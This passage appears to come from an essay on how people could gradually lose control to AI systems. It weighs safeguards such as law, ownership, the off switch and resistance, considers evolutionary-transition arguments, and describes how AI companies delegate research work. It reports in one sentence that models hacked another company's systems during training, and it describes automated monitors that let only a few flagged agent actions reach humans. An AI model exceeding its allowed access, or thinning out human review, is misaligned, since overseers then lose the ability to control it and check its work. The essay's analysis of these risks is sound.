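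A long operating lifetime would make the last step harder to undo. If machines ran a country's courts for sixty years, no working lawyer would have seen a human judge decide a case. People could train new judges from the written records, but they would have to trust beginners over a system with sixty years of experience. If the machines lasted only a few years, people would at least have to choose again each time they replaced them.

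The route explains how machines in general could become dominant, but it gives less support to the claim about superhuman machines. A company that automates to save money only needs machines that are cheap and good enough. Superhuman cognition would be the explanation if people handed over decisions because machines made them better than any person could. That seems more likely at a central bank than at a call centre, and the decisions that matter most to the claim are more like the central bank's.

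Companies might also hand over control before they replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous machines. These teams' work might express different values from the work of people alone. If the teams still outcompeted people because they were more efficient, a growing amount of important work would depart from human values. For example, a newspaper whose reporters relied on assistants might publish twice as many stories as its rivals, and the assistants' patterns of emphasis would spread even though every story had a human byline.

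But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people have an 80 percent chance of becoming heavily dependent on machines, a 50 percent chance of losing their influence if that happens, and a 50 percent chance of never recovering it if they lose it. The chance of permanent disempowerment would be 20 percent, a quarter of the chance of dependence.

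### Law, ownership and the off switch

The most obvious reply is that the law would keep people in charge. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers whether A-corps, companies that AI systems would run, might hasten people's loss of power. It answers that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, especially to people who had lost their jobs, and that humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

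Redistribution would relieve poverty but would not give people control, since someone can receive a generous payment and have no say over anything else. The right to vote addresses control better, but Kulveit and colleagues would question whether votes can steer a government that no longer needs the voters. Pensioners in rich countries are some evidence against that doubt, because they keep their votes and their incomes although employers no longer need their work. But younger workers have good reason to protect pensioners, because they expect to become pensioners themselves, and machines will never have that reason to protect people.

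Ownership raises similar problems. People who owned the machines could live on the returns, as retired people live on their savings, and could tell the machines what to do. But property rights depend on the courts and police that enforce them, and by the third step of the gradual route those are automated too. Ownership might also be very unequal. If a hundred families owned nearly all the machines and used them to rule, most people would lose their influence, but people would still be making the decisions. That would be a familiar form of tyranny carried out with better tools, so it would not show that the machines differed in kind.

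People can also switch machines off, and developers may learn to build systems that never resist it, but an off switch preserves control only if people can accept the consequences of using it. Recent events show that companies are willing to stop a system during development. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Pausing training is much easier than switching off a system that millions of people depend on as they do on electricity. A country that switched its machines off alone might also fall behind its rivals.

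Some critics of the gradual account expect people to see the danger in time, because voters and shareholders could have honest AI advisers that would warn them before an organisation slipped out of their control. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would take everyone by surprise. But a warning helps only people who can act on it, so the advice would be most useful early, while institutions still needed human cooperation.

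Consumer demand also gives people influence, because companies have to make what customers will buy. But automated companies and governments are customers too. If total output rose thirtyfold while household spending only tripled, households' share of demand would fall to a tenth of what it had been. Households might be three times as rich but have much less influence over what the economy produced.

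Each of these safeguards has some value. The gradual account shows that they depend on one another, but not that they would all fail. The right to vote protects property, and the need for workers protects the right to vote. People would be in serious trouble only if several safeguards weakened together, which Kulveit and colleagues expect if the same machines can replace people everywhere.

### Whether people would resist

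Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main actor and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse. He argues that in real societies, people notice that they are losing power and organise against it, and companies and governments respond. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so the process might branch or reverse.

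Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people then decide whether to walk through. He accepts that physical and technical limits constrain the future, but argues that institutions, interests and beliefs also shape it, and that the gradual scenarios leave out most of their influence.

Jedlička is right that it is unrealistic to predict no opposition. Workers who lose their jobs will vote, strike and protest. But the gradual account also explains why opposition might fail later. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and mutinies work because states need their soldiers. The timing of resistance may therefore matter more than its strength. Jedlička's objection is strong against the prediction that decisions will pass smoothly to machines from now on, but much weaker if machines already do most of the work.

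Jedlička also proposes the idea of a social singularity, a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI rather than by the AI itself. In a bank run, a financially sound bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Fear of superhuman machines could likewise cause a war or a revolution before any such machine existed. That might be a break in history, but the machines' properties would not explain it, because the fear would have had the same effect even if the machines were never built.

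### A major evolutionary transition

Biologists have a stricter standard for a fundamental change in how life is organised. In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The ancestors of the cells in a human body lived and divided on their own, but a liver cell reproduces only as part of the body. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) lists chromosomes and complex cells among the other standard examples.

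Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI could undergo such a transition fairly soon. Natural selection can act on human–AI pairs only if children inherit the interactions with AI that affect survival and reproduction. Children already inherit their parents' genes, so someone would only have to copy the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. If one family's assistant gave unusually good advice about health and raising children, the family would leave more descendants, each with a copy of the assistant, and that combination of genes and assistant would become more common. Rainey points out that cultural practices could impose this arrangement from outside, so neither people nor AI would have to evolve it first.

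Long-lived superhuman machines would not meet the standard even if they took over every important decision, because people could still have children without them. A population that depended on machines for food might collapse if the machines stopped, but some people would survive and reproduce, as people did before modern farming. The machines do not fit the definition well either, since they never reproduced independently.

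A long operating lifetime could even make Rainey's kind of transition less likely. Selection needs differences between human-machine pairs. If one durable machine advised everybody, no family would have a better adviser to pass on, whereas separate assistants for each family could vary and be inherited. Selection would also have little time to work within a century, which contains about four human generations.

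Researchers disagree on whether people have already been through an evolutionary transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that a closed group of humans and its culture formed a higher-level organism more than half a million years ago. Carmel speculates instead that whole societies are gradually turning into crude organisms. If either view is right, machines would be joining a process that had already begun.

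The biological standard also doesn't show whether people or machines make the decisions. Shi asks what a human–AI composite with some properties of an evolutionary individual would still need to become a cognitive one. Plants, for example, are evolutionary individuals but can't make decisions such as setting research priorities. A society could therefore fail to meet the biological standard and still have lost control to its machines. Nor would failing to meet it rule out a break in history, since farming was such a break and didn't meet it either.

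### Decisions that people delegate today

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of delegation because their staff have the newest systems and strong reasons to use them. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" refers to AL4 on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

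At AL5, a system would identify a problem, work out a solution, and then develop, test and deploy it without human involvement. This is much closer to the sense of "decide" that Harari's argument requires. Anthropic said that Claude had not reached AL5 in any area measured. OpenAI made a similar distinction that month in *Research acceleration*, which announced an automated research intern but added that "people still set our research priorities".

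The 26 percent figure should be read with some caution. Anthropic calls the index a prototype, based it on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. It also has commercial reasons to present its models as capable. Even so, rating errors alone would be unlikely to explain an increase from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

Human supervision of AI agents can involve very little direct review by people. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time. A monitoring system screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. People set up this arrangement and can change it, so they have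 not lost control, but they rely on machines to choose the few decisions they see.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path to a future in which efficiency keeps rising while humans retain control over direction. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000. Each person would have to direct and check the work of 100, with less than five minutes of an eight-hour day for what one person used to produce in a day. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company could accept slower work or let machines do more of the reviewing. Its competitors face the same choice, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines begins with companies that cannot let themselves be slower than their rivals.
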